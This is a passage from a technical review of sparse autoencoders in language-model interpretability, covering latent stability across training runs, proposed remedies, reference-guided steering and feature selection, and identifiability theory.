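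Their examples also show why the threshold matters. In one pair with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs on different amounts of data converge on the same latents if training finds the best solution and the loss has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, but more data cannot make the best dictionary unique.

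### Unstable latents in a stable region

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the 768-dimensional activations of one GPT-2 layer. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

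About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The stable share is higher than the 42% from Paulo and Belrose, but this test did not take the encoder into account, and the model and dictionary were different. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and contributed much less to reconstruction. About 39% of their automatic descriptions included the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

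The type of sparsity made a large difference:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 version was by far the most stable but reconstructed the activations least well. Longer training at first reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK version, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

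Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents gave a good approximation of the unstable latents in other runs. They conclude that the unstable latents often occupy the same part of the activation space in different runs but point in different directions within it, which is the rotation problem confined to that part of the space.

An artificial dataset with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them crowded into a single plane, shows how this can happen. The SAEs recovered the other 80 directions in nearly every run, but latents for the crowded directions reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions in a plane can produce the same sums, and sparsity did not identify the right set.

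In GPT-2 the shared region is much larger than a plane, with about 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768 by the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used. A random subspace of that size would already contain around 60% of the variance of a random direction, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising. A classifier that learned to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run worked almost equally well in another, which is better evidence of a shared region. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

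### Very large activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the latents with the largest effect on a model's prediction loss were less likely than random latents to have a match in another run. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the stable latents contribute most to reconstruction.

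The cause is the extreme tokens that also disrupt ICA. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction $v$, the first principal component. To reproduce an activation $cv$, an SAE can use one latent with direction $v$. It can also use two latents,

$$d_1 = v\cos\theta + u\sin\theta, \qquad d_2 = v\cos\theta - u\sin\theta$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. If both have the value $c/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $cv$. TopK has no preference between these solutions as long as they fit within the limit of $k$ latents, so each run can settle on a different $u$. At an angle of 60 degrees, latents from two runs with unrelated choices of $u$ have a cosine of only 0.25.

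This also explains why such latents look important, since setting $d_1$ to zero leaves the $u$ part of $d_2$ uncancelled. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part perpendicular to $v$ from each of the top 50 latents, and this caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

An L1 penalty favors $\theta = 0$, because the two values add up to $c/\cos\theta$, which is smallest there. In every model tested, L1 SAEs shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 latents between runs.

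Delisle and Tan's own remedy keeps TopK. They subtract the part of each activation along $v$, train the SAE on the rest, and add that part back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving latents partly aligned with $v$ out of the ranking worked about as well and required no retraining. But across the whole dictionary, only 44% to 68% of latents had a match even after $v$ was removed, so large activations explain the strange ranking but not the instability in general. The ranking problem was absent in two Gemma models, where 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents were already shared.

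The same direction can make reconstruction look much better than it is. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside $v$.

### Attempts at a remedy

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) applies statistical identifiability (introduced in the section on ICA) to SAEs. It defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if two independent runs with unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign.

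The codes need a separate condition because a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. If a dictionary contains three different directions in a plane, any two of them can reproduce any point in it, so two encoders can use the same dictionary and activate different latents. To prevent this, Nelson and colleagues want latents that are active together to have directions nearly at right angles. Formally, the length of the reconstruction has to stay close to the length of the code:

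$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert W_{\text{dec}}z\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

Checking this for every possible combination of latents is impractical, so their version covers only the latents active in pairs of codes that actually occur. They prove that this version makes the SAE nearly identifiable if reconstruction is accurate and the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

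Their method makes three changes to TopK. It allows negative values, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. It adds a penalty for overlap between latents that tend to be active together. The final version also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code in five steps. On artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the three changes together raised the average cosine between matched latents from 0.61 to 0.999. The results on Pythia-160M were much less clear:

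| Version | Reconstruction error | Average cosine between matched latents | Overlap in which latents are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative values | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With negative values and penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With all three changes | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

No version beat TopK on both reconstruction and agreement between dictionaries. The five-step encoder, which worked almost perfectly on the artificial data, gave the best reconstruction and the worst agreement on real activations. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training. Real activations may also fail to meet the conditions of the proof.

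Chen and colleagues instead adjust the encoder's biases during training so that groups of latents are active at chosen rates. They prove that a simplified version of this method recovers every true direction if each activation is a sparse sum of features with nonnegative coefficients. The proof assumes this model, so it cannot establish that a real network's activations follow it. They also report more consistent latents than the usual methods produce on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

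A simpler idea is to penalize large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among latents still in use after training, the share that matched between runs rose from under 2% to about 35%.

But about 90% of the latents stopped working. In the setting with 40 active latents, the number in use fell from 16,384 to 1,699. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to check. The number of shared latents did rise as well as the percentage, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to roughly 600 (about 35% of 1,699).

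They also report that steering with a latent's direction succeeded 13.0% of the time with the penalty and 6.3% without it. The 13.0% figure leaves out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalized SAE, because the automatic method produced no valid description for them. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 8.0% and removes most of the improvement.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used those that reappeared most often as the starting dictionary for a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE had far fewer unstable latents and reconstructed the activations nearly as well as a standard SAE. This is the clearest gain in stability with little loss in reconstruction, but it requires training several SAEs to get one.

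### Agreement and truth

If a network has one true set of features and two runs return different sets, at least one run is wrong or incomplete. Agreement between runs is therefore a minimum requirement for claiming that an SAE has found the network's features. A clear description of a latent is not a substitute for that agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that few latents were stable across runs but automatic descriptions could still score highly.

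The requirement applies more strictly to the whole dictionary than to any one latent. If a dictionary is too small for all the features, two runs may each find a different part of the true set. A latent that appears in only one run could therefore be real, but showing that requires other evidence.

Latents can also match between SAEs for reasons other than representing a true feature. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Google's Gemma Scope collection started from the same random weights, which probably contributed to an earlier finding that latents matched well between layers. The loss can also produce matches. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that matched between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. But 73% of those top latents were only partly aligned with the dominant direction,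 so the penalty had made them match between runs without turning them into separate features.

Absorption is a likely source of errors that repeat across runs. If it lowers the loss in one run, it lowers the loss in the others, so every run may learn the same latent for "starts with L, except for lion". More runs would then make that latent look more trustworthy, but testing it on words labelled by their first letter would show that it misses "lion".

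## Using a reference with a sparse autoencoder

Labels that reveal a faulty latent, such as the one that misses "lion", can also help an investigator find a good one. The investigator can use a reference to choose among the latents of a trained SAE, or use an SAE to break up a direction computed from a reference. Both approaches work on a finished model. The investigator can instead reserve a direction for the feature during training, but this requires labels at that stage and produces a different model.

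### Choosing among finished latents

The simplest way to combine a reference with an SAE is to rank the latents by their correlation with the reference. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) use the model's results as the reference, which is 1 when the model succeeds at a task, for example by answering an exam question correctly or refusing a harmful request, and 0 when it fails. They tested the method on two fairly small language models, Gemma-2 2B and LLaMA-3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 16,000 and 32,000 latents per layer.

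For each latent, they recorded its activity on the tokens the model generated and computed the correlation with the reference. If an answer had several tokens, they took the highest value. The calculation needs only a few running totals per latent, so the computer doesn't have to store any activations. The main version of the method then selects the most positively correlated latent in each layer and, during generation, adds this vector to the layer's activation:

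$$c_i d_i, \qquad c_i = \text{average of } z_i \text{ over the successful answers}$$

Here $z_i$ is the latent's value and $d_i$ is its direction. A latent that correlates with success doesn't necessarily cause it, so a pruned version keeps only the latents that each raise accuracy on separate validation examples when added alone.

The results for Gemma were mixed. With 4,000 labelled examples, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 52.2% to 55.5%. With 108 examples, the refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 46.6% to 73.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 40.3% and varied widely between runs.

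Both gains came from impure references. Gemma often answered MMLU questions with something other than A, B, C or D, so success required the right format as well as the right knowledge. Forcing the unsteered model to pick one of the four letters gave 55.4%, practically the same as steering. Cho and colleagues argue that format is not the main cause, because they kept 89% of the gain after removing the latents whose descriptions mentioned formatting, punctuation or code. But that version scored 55.1%, no better than the forced choice, and a latent described as "medical" could affect the format too.

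HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so its labels cannot distinguish refusing harmful requests from refusing in general. In one run, steering raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 46.4% to 60.4%, but also raised the rate for harmless requests from 2.4% to 21.9%.

### Many latents and few labels

Unrelated latents also match the reference slightly by chance, as in the ICA-R example with 1,000 labels. A large dictionary makes this problem worse, because the strongest chance match tends to get stronger as the investigator tries more latents. With $n$ labels, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$. The largest of 16,384 independent chance correlations is typically about 4 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 409,600 (25 layers of Gemma) is about 4.7 above.

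| Labels | Best chance correlation, one layer | Best chance correlation, 25 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 4,000 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The real figures would be somewhat lower, since many latents are rarely active or resemble each other.

To come first reliably, the right latent has to beat the best chance match even when its own sample correlation happens to be low. Allowing two standard deviations for this gives a rough rule for one layer:

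$$\rho\sqrt n \ge 4 + 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{36}{\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the latent's true correlation with the reference. A latent with a true correlation of 0.3 needs about 400 labels, and one with 0.1 needs about 3,600. With 108 labels, the latent at 0.3 would come first only about one time in five. Cho and colleagues recommend 4,000 examples for stable results, which by this rule is enough for correlations down to about 0.1.

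On HarmBench, the best latent in each layer had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.78, far too large to be due to chance. The ranking of the latents is much less certain, because each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.05. A latent described as "negative sentiments or refusals" had a correlation of 0.71, while one for semicolons had 0.69 and one for food had 0.75. A refusal differs from a helpful reply in nearly every word, and many latents can therefore track it. On GSM8K, which had 1,000 labels, the best latents in six of the 25 layers had correlations between 0.16 and 0.19, not far above the 0.13 that chance would produce.

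As a control, Cho and colleagues shuffled the MMLU labels and repeated the procedure. Accuracy fell to 6%, and it was equally low with randomly chosen latents. The real labels therefore carry information, but this test is easy to pass because adding arbitrary latents breaks the model. Cho and colleagues report the control only for MMLU, where 4,000 labels make selection errors relatively unlikely.

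A better safeguard is to measure the selected latent's correlation again on labels that weren't used to choose it. The pruned version does something similar with its validation examples, but it had only about 12 of them for HarmBench, so a single reply changes the refusal rate by 8 percentage points. Pruning lowered the average refusal rate on HarmBench from 73.8% to 66.1% and increased the standard deviation between runs from 8.8 to 20.2 points.

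Adding more labels doesn't help if the dictionary has no suitable latent. This training run may have missed the feature, or splitting and absorption may have spread it over several latents.

### Splitting a difference of means

An investigator can also compute a direction from the reference and then use an SAE to split it into features. This can help because a difference of means can blend several features, as it did with French and cooking. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) try to separate these features by training a small SAE on differences between activations instead of on the activations.

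They compared biomedical answers with answers to general instructions, and unsafe answers with safe ones, sampling 8,192 prompts and answers from each dataset. They ran both comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, at half and three-quarters of each model's depth, for a total of eight cases.

For the activation $x_i^+$ of each token in the target group, they found the most similar activation $x_{j(i)}^-$ in a batch from the comparison group and subtracted it:

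$$v_i = x_i^+ - x_{j(i)}^-$$

An activation reflects both the token and its context. Subtracting a close match should cancel much of what the token contributes and leave the difference in context.

The SAE has only 16 latents, about four of which are active at a time. Its decoder adds no constant, so it approximates each difference as a sum of the 16 directions with weights that are never negative:

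$$v_i \approx z_{i,1}d_1 + z_{i,2}d_2 + \dots + z_{i,16}d_{16}$$

The average of the $v_i$ is only approximately the difference of means, because one comparison activation can be the closest match for many target activations. But when Hiramatsu and colleagues passed the difference of means through the SAE, the result had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, so the 16 directions account for nearly all of it.

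#### Naming and filtering the directions

Because the SAE's directions come without labels, Hiramatsu and colleagues added each one to the model's activations and had GPT-5.4 describe how the replies to ten instructions changed. Other language models judged whether each description was relevant to the target group and scored from 0 to 2 how well it matched further replies. Relevant directions that averaged more than 1 went to a panel of language models, which voted for a set without duplicates.

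Between two and seven of the 16 directions remained in each case. For biomedical answers at three-quarters of Qwen's depth, the remaining directions represented cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and clinical disease.

#### Consistency

The main test measures whether a direction has the same effect on every prompt. Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the model's replies to 128 new instructions and had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each reply. They then converted each name into a vector that represents its meaning. The consistency score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors. The table shows the number of surviving directions in brackets.

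| Case | Difference of means | SAE | Random differences | Singular value decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, Qwen, half depth | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) | 0.396 (4) |
| Biomedical, Qwen, three-quarters | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) | 0.452 (3) |
| Biomedical, Llama, half depth | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) | 0.554 (5) |
| Biomedical, Llama, three-quarters | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) | 0.325 (1) |
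| Unsafe, Qwen, half depth | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.549 (2) | 0.384 (7) |
| Unsafe, Qwen, three-quarters | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.230 (1) | 0.446 (4) |
| Unsafe, Llama, half depth | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.276 (2) | 0.373 (4) |
| Unsafe, Llama, three-quarters | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | none | 0.385 (1) |

The SAE directions were more consistent than the difference of means in seven of the eight cases. In the other case, the difference of means was mostly about cyberattacks, so it was already consistent.

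This comparison favours the SAE, because only the SAE directions went through a filter that rewards consistent effects. An experiment in the appendix measures the filter's contribution by applying it to 16 randomly chosen differences $v_i$ instead of the SAE directions. Across the seven cases where at least one random difference passed the filter, the average score was 0.24 for the difference of means, 0.30 for the random differences and 0.42 for the SAE. The filter alone therefore explains about a third of the SAE's improvement over the difference of means. In total, 36 SAE directions passed the filter, compared with 13 from the same number of random differences.

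Singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that capture most of the differences, did about as well on consistency, but its directions were often less related to the target group. In the last case, its only remaining direction made the model use the word "online", yet scored higher than the average of the SAE's four directions, which were about disruption, manipulation, hacking and explosives. A direction can therefore score high on consistency without representing the feature the investigator wants.

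The number of components also depends on the settings. In one case, increasing the SAE from 16 to 128 latents raised the number of surviving components from 7 to 33. A second training run found the same broad topics but divided them differently, giving six directions instead of four for the first case in the table. Hiramatsu and colleagues accept that the decomposition is not unique. They also found that subtracting one component from the difference of means could change the model's behaviour, mostly at the earlier layer.

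The reference limits the search to what differs between the groups, but it doesn't identify which component is the target. Here language models choose it, with no human labels to check the choice against. As with sentiment and topic earlier, the SAE cannot separate features that always change together.

### Cleaning a direction with written descriptions

Training an SAE on differences takes thousands of examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, work with only 50 pairs by using an existing SAE with about 65,000 latents and a written description of each. One member of each pair shows a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other doesn't. They compute the difference of means $v$ and list the latents that are more active when the behaviour is present. GPT-4o-mini then judges from the descriptions which of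 these latents are relevant. The refined direction is

$$v' = \alpha_1 v - \alpha_2 v_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{useful}}$$

where $v_{\text{noise}}$ combines the directions of the irrelevant latents. The vector $v_{\text{useful}}$ averages the directions of latents that the 50 pairs missed but whose descriptions resemble those of the relevant ones. By this standard, more than 93% of the latents in the original direction were irrelevant.

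Wang and colleagues tested five behaviours on Llama-3-8B with 50 questions each. The average success rate was 37.6% without steering, 45.6% with the difference of means and 56.4% with the refined direction. An earlier method that chooses latents by their activity alone averaged only 39.2%, as one might expect when choosing among 65,000 latents with 50 pairs. Wang and colleagues tuned the refined method's four settings separately for each behaviour, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

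A weakness of the formula for $v_{\text{noise}}$ is that it weights each irrelevant latent by its average activity when the behaviour is present, not by how much that activity differs between the two groups. Suppose one irrelevant latent averages 10.1 with the behaviour and 10.0 without it, and another averages 1.0 with it and 0 without it. They contribute about 0.1 and 1.0 to the difference of means, but their weights in $v_{\text{noise}}$ are 0.91 and 0.09. No choice of $\alpha_2$ can cancel both, and any value large enough to remove the second would make the model strongly suppress the first.

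### Anchoring a feature during training

All of these methods are limited to the directions the network has already learned. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose the direction in advance and train the network to use it. "Sparse" in the title refers to the small number of labels. Their network is an ordinary autoencoder, without a sparsity penalty, that learns to encode and reconstruct colours.

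The encoder turns the red, green and blue values of a colour into a code $z$ with four or five entries, rescaled to length one. The decoder turns the code back into a colour $\hat x$. To anchor red to the first coordinate, they set $v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and minimize

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{sep}}\,\underset{i \ne j}{\text{mean}}\,(z_i^\top z_j)^{100} + \lambda_{\text{red}}\,\ell\,(1 - z^\top v)$$

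where $\ell$ is 1 if the colour has a red label and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The separation term keeps codes from bunching together, and the high power means that it affects only codes that are almost parallel. Two codes with a cosine of 0.99 contribute 0.37, while two with a cosine of 0.9 contribute less than 0.0001. The last term pulls labelled colours towards the first coordinate. A variant confines a feature to several coordinates by penalizing the squares of all the others, which suits features such as hue that form a circle.

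Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 autoencoders for each experiment. On average, about 83 of the 96,064 training examples (less than 0.1%) had a red label. This share is low partly because the training data repeated only 512 distinct colours, about 188 times each. Pure red received a label on 8% of its appearances. By their labelling formula, roughly 30 of the 512 colours, or 6%, would receive at least one label during training. A language model trained on most of its texts only once might need labels for a larger share of them.

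They then tried to remove red in two ways. While the model runs, suppression reduces the part of a code that points towards $v$. Weight ablation permanently zeroes all weights into and out of the first coordinate. The table shows the increase in squared reconstruction error, averaged over the three colour channels. Before either intervention, every error was 0.00. For comparison, rebuilding red as medium grey gives an error of 0.25, and rebuilding it as a random colour gives 0.33 on average.

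| Colour | Attraction only, suppression | Attraction only, ablation | With repulsion, suppression | With repulsion, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With attraction alone, ablation destroyed cyan as well as red. The loss pulls red to the positive end of the first coordinate but does not constrain the negative end, and the network placed cyan, the opposite of red, there. Suppression left cyan intact because it affects only codes that point towards red.

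The version with repulsion applies two further penalties to every colour, whether labelled or not:

$$\lambda_1 z_1^2 + \lambda_2\max(0, -z_1)$$

where $z_1$ is now the first entry of the code. The first penalty keeps other colours away from this coordinate, and the second discourages use of its negative end. They are strong early in training, and the pull on labelled colours takes over later. Ablation then removed red without affecting cyan.

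Fraser and Wielopolski selected the one model shown in the table for each design by how specifically the intervention affected red. They measured this across all 60 runs by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error, with 1 as a perfect score. Suppression in the version without repulsion averaged 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02). Ablation in the version with repulsion was less dependable, averaging 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15).

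Anchoring fixes the order and sign of the component before training starts, because red will be the positive end of coordinate 1. The labels still determine what the coordinate comes to represent. If annotators also labelled most orange objects red, the loss would pull orange to the same place.

Colours are also an easy case, with three input numbers and at least four coordinates to store them in, so there is enough room for the features. Even here, Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed values of $\lambda$ that worked well and had to adjust them by hand during training. In a language model, the residual stream could carry the feature around the anchored layer, and they leave open whether anchoring can prevent this.

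## What a reference settles and what it leaves open

Anchoring fixes which coordinate will hold red, and at which end, but the meaning of "red" still depends on the labels. A reference applied to a finished network has the same weakness, and one equation shows why. Whitening turns the activations into $z = Rs$, where column $R_i$ is the whitened direction of feature $i$. If the features are uncorrelated and the reference correlates with feature $i$ at $\rho_i$, averaging $rz$ over the inputs gives

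$$E[rz] = \rho_1R_1 + \rho_2R_2 + \dots + \rho_dR_d$$

We compute the left side of the equation from the data. A pure reference correlates only with the target, so only the term $\rho_1R_1$ remains and the vector points along the target. An impure reference also correlates with other features, so the vector is a blend, and the equation does not determine how to split it.

Even a pure reference fixes only one feature's direction. With 4,096 features, whitening leaves 8,386,560 angles free, and fixing one direction removes 4,095 of them. The other features can still rotate among themselves, but this doesn't matter to an investigator who wants only the target.

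| Ambiguity | When a reference removes it | What can stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The reference favours one feature over all the others | The choice between two features that it favours about equally |
| Sign | The investigator knows whether the reference rises or falls with the feature | The sign, if the reference tracks only how much the feature varies |
| Scale | Only relative to the reference's own units | The size of the feature in any other units |
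| Rotation | The reference is pure, or the features are non-Gaussian and it leads the search to the right one | A blend of the target with other features |
| Feature values in superposition | Never by itself | Interference from overlapping features |

The criterion for selecting a feature depends on the method. An investigator picking from a finished list of components takes the one that correlates most strongly with the reference. In ICA-R without a threshold, the selection depends on a feature's kurtosis as well as its correlation. Sampling error can also change the ranking. If the true correlation with the reference is 0.6 for the target and 0.5 for a distractor, the distractor would have the higher measured correlation roughly one time in six with 100 labels, but almost never with 1,000.

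The sign is easy to determine with a label that is 1 for refusals and 0 otherwise. The reference that marked product reviews in the earlier example doesn't determine the sign, because sentiment varied more in reviews but was no more positive on average.

The length of the recovered direction depends on the units of the reference. Suppose a rudeness rating has variance one and correlates at 0.6 with the feature, and the activations contain no noise. Converting the regression filter into a direction gives $0.6a_1/0.36 = 1.67a_1$, the change in the activation that goes with one more point of rating. If the annotators had used a scale with twice as many points, the vector would be half as long. The length of a difference of means is less reliable. If annotators mislabel a random tenth of the inputs in each of two equal groups, the difference keeps its direction but comes out 20% too short.

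### Gaussian features and an impure reference

Take the impure reference from earlier, $r = 0.6s_1 + 0.3s_2 + \text{noise}$, but suppose that the features and the noise are all Gaussian. Now define two new features:

$$s_1' = 0.89s_1 + 0.45s_2, \qquad s_2' = -0.45s_1 + 0.89s_2$$

They are uncorrelated and have variance one. Because they are Gaussian, they are also independent. In terms of the new features, the reference is

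$$r = 0.67s_1' + \text{noise}$$

so it looks like a pure reference for a feature that is really a blend. If the original directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the new ones are (1.16, 0.36) and (0.09, 0.72). Both accounts predict exactly the same joint distribution of activations and reference. No statistic can distinguish them, however many inputs the investigator collects.

ICA-R fails on Gaussian data because it has no gradient to follow. For such data $E[z(w^\top z)^3] = 3w$, so FastICA's kurtosis update is zero and only sampling error moves the filter. The $\tanh$ version has the same problem.

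Elimination can still recover a single Gaussian target among non-Gaussian features. For example, reference deflation can find each non-Gaussian distractor and subtract it from the reference until only the target is left. This is practical for one or two distractors but much less so for fifty small ones.

### Correlated features

Even with a perfect reference, $r = s_1$, the earlier example with correlated features gave $a_1 + 0.5a_2$ instead of $a_1$. For any correlation $\rho$ between features 1 and 2, the covariance with the activations is

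$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, r) = a_1 + \rho a_2$$

More data of the same kind doesn't remove the second term. FastICA can't remove it exactly either, because it forces its components to be uncorrelated.

A second reference can. If the investigator also knows $s_2$, regressing the activations on both references at once returns $a_1$ and $a_2$ separately. If the second reference is noisy and correlates with feature 2 at $q$, the regression returns

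$$a_1 + \rho\,\frac{1-q^2}{1-q^2\rho^2}\,a_2$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, a second reference of quality 0.6 only lowers the weight on $a_2$ from 0.5 to 0.35, while one of quality 0.9 lowers it to 0.12. Strong correlation between the features also makes the regression less precise. At $\rho = 0.95$, estimating $a_1$ as accurately as with uncorrelated features takes about ten times as many inputs, and at $\rho = 1$ the regression can't estimate $a_1$ with any amount of data.

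### Three features in two dimensions

In an earlier example with three features in two dimensions, a clean reference gave the right direction but no linear filter could read the feature without interference. A more symmetrical arrangement leads to a general formula for the loss. Place three independent features with variance one at 120 degrees to each other in a plane:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = (-0.5, 0.87), \qquad a_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$$

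The covariance of the activations with a perfect reference is again $a_1$. Their covariance matrix is 1.5 times the identity, which makes the best linear filter $\tfrac23a_1$. Its output is

$$\tfrac23s_1 - \tfrac13s_2 - \tfrac13s_3$$

and this correlates with feature 1 at only $\sqrt{2/3} = 0.82$. In general, if $d$ independent features of equal variance are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the best linear filter correlates with its feature at $\sqrt{m/d}$. For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.25.

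Such a low correlation can be misleading when features are rare. Suppose each of the three features is either present or absent, and is present on 10% of inputs. The dot product of the activation with $a_1$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 when feature 1 is present and 0, −0.5 or −1 when it is absent. A cutoff at 0.25 therefore detects feature 1 correctly unless all three features are present, which happens on 0.1% of inputs. The linear output still has a correlation of 0.82, because the correlation depends only on the variances. The cutoff, which is nonlinear, removes nearly all of the error.

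The same thing can happen in a large layer. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, studies filters that simply use each feature's own direction. If the $d$ directions are random, $k$ features with values between −1 and 1 are active, and there is no noise, then

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

dimensions are enough to keep every error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The required width grows in proportion to $k$. The nearly quadratic requirement that Shi and colleagues reported applies only if one linear map has to work for every possible combination of active features.

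With 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the formula allows about 31 active features if every error must stay below 0.5 with 99% probability. The typical interference is then about 0.09, compared with a signal of 1 from an active yes/no feature. A cutoff would therefore detect the feature almost perfectly, even though the filter's correlation with it is only 0.25.

Real directions are not random, however. According to Vompa, features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. A filter for December would then respond to Christmas too, and a cutoff might not help.

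### What identifiability theorems assume

Several theorems show how other kinds of outside information can help in these cases. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) provides a general way to work out which ambiguities a set of assumptions leaves, which is useful for comparing these theorems. The method is to consider every way of changing the features and compensating for the change in the mixing. An ambiguity remains only if the changed features and the changed mixing each still satisfy the assumptions made about them.

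When the mixing is linear and there are as many features as dimensions, this reproduces the earlier results. Whitening leaves rotations and reflections undetermined, and under the conditions of Comon's theorem only the order and signs of the features remain undetermined.

Squires and Ravikumar leave outside information to future work, but a pure reference fits into the same scheme. It adds the requirement that the changed features keep the same correlations with the reference, $(\rho_1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The only rotations that satisfy this are those that leave the target unchanged.

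They also cover sparse dictionaries with more features than dimensions. Such a dictionary is identifiable up to order and scale if at most $s$ features are active at once, every combination of $s$ features occurs with a continuous range of values, and any $2s$ directions are linearly independent. The three features at 120 degrees meet the last condition for $s = 1$ because any two of their directions are linearly independent, although all three together are not.

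An investigator can test a trained SAE's dictionary for this last condition, but an exact test is impractical for large dictionaries. A quicker test is sufficient: the condition holds if the largest cosine between any two directions is below $1/(2s-1)$. With $s = 32$ active latents the limit is 0.016, but in any set of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, at least one pair has a cosine of about 0.035 or more. An SAE of that size therefore cannot pass the quick test, though it might still satisfy the condition. Squires and Ravikumar caution that passing would only show that the dictionary is unique among models that meet the assumptions. The network itself might not meet them.

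#### Variances that change between environments

Gaussian features become identifiable if their variances change. In the example of reviews and other texts, only the variance of sentiment changed. In *Separation Is a Riesz Energy*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2026) let the variance of every feature change across several environments, which could be different kinds of text, while the mixing stays the same. They call the list of a feature's variances its signature. If no two features have proportional signatures, the covariances identify all the directions, apart from their order and sign.

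An investigator who knows the target's signature can extract that feature alone. Let $\Sigma_k$ be the covariance of the whitened activations in environment $k$, and let $p_k$ be the target's variance there. Leaving out the weights that Bi and colleagues give to the environments, the method computes

$$H = \sum_k (\Sigma_k - p_kI)^2$$

The direction of a feature with variances $q_k$ is an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\sum_k(q_k - p_k)^2$, which is zero for the target and positive for every other feature. If the target has variances 1.5 and 0.5 in two environments and a distractor has 0.8 and 1.2, the distractor's eigenvalue is 0.98. The signature is therefore a kind of reference, but it contains only one number per environment and no labels for individual inputs.

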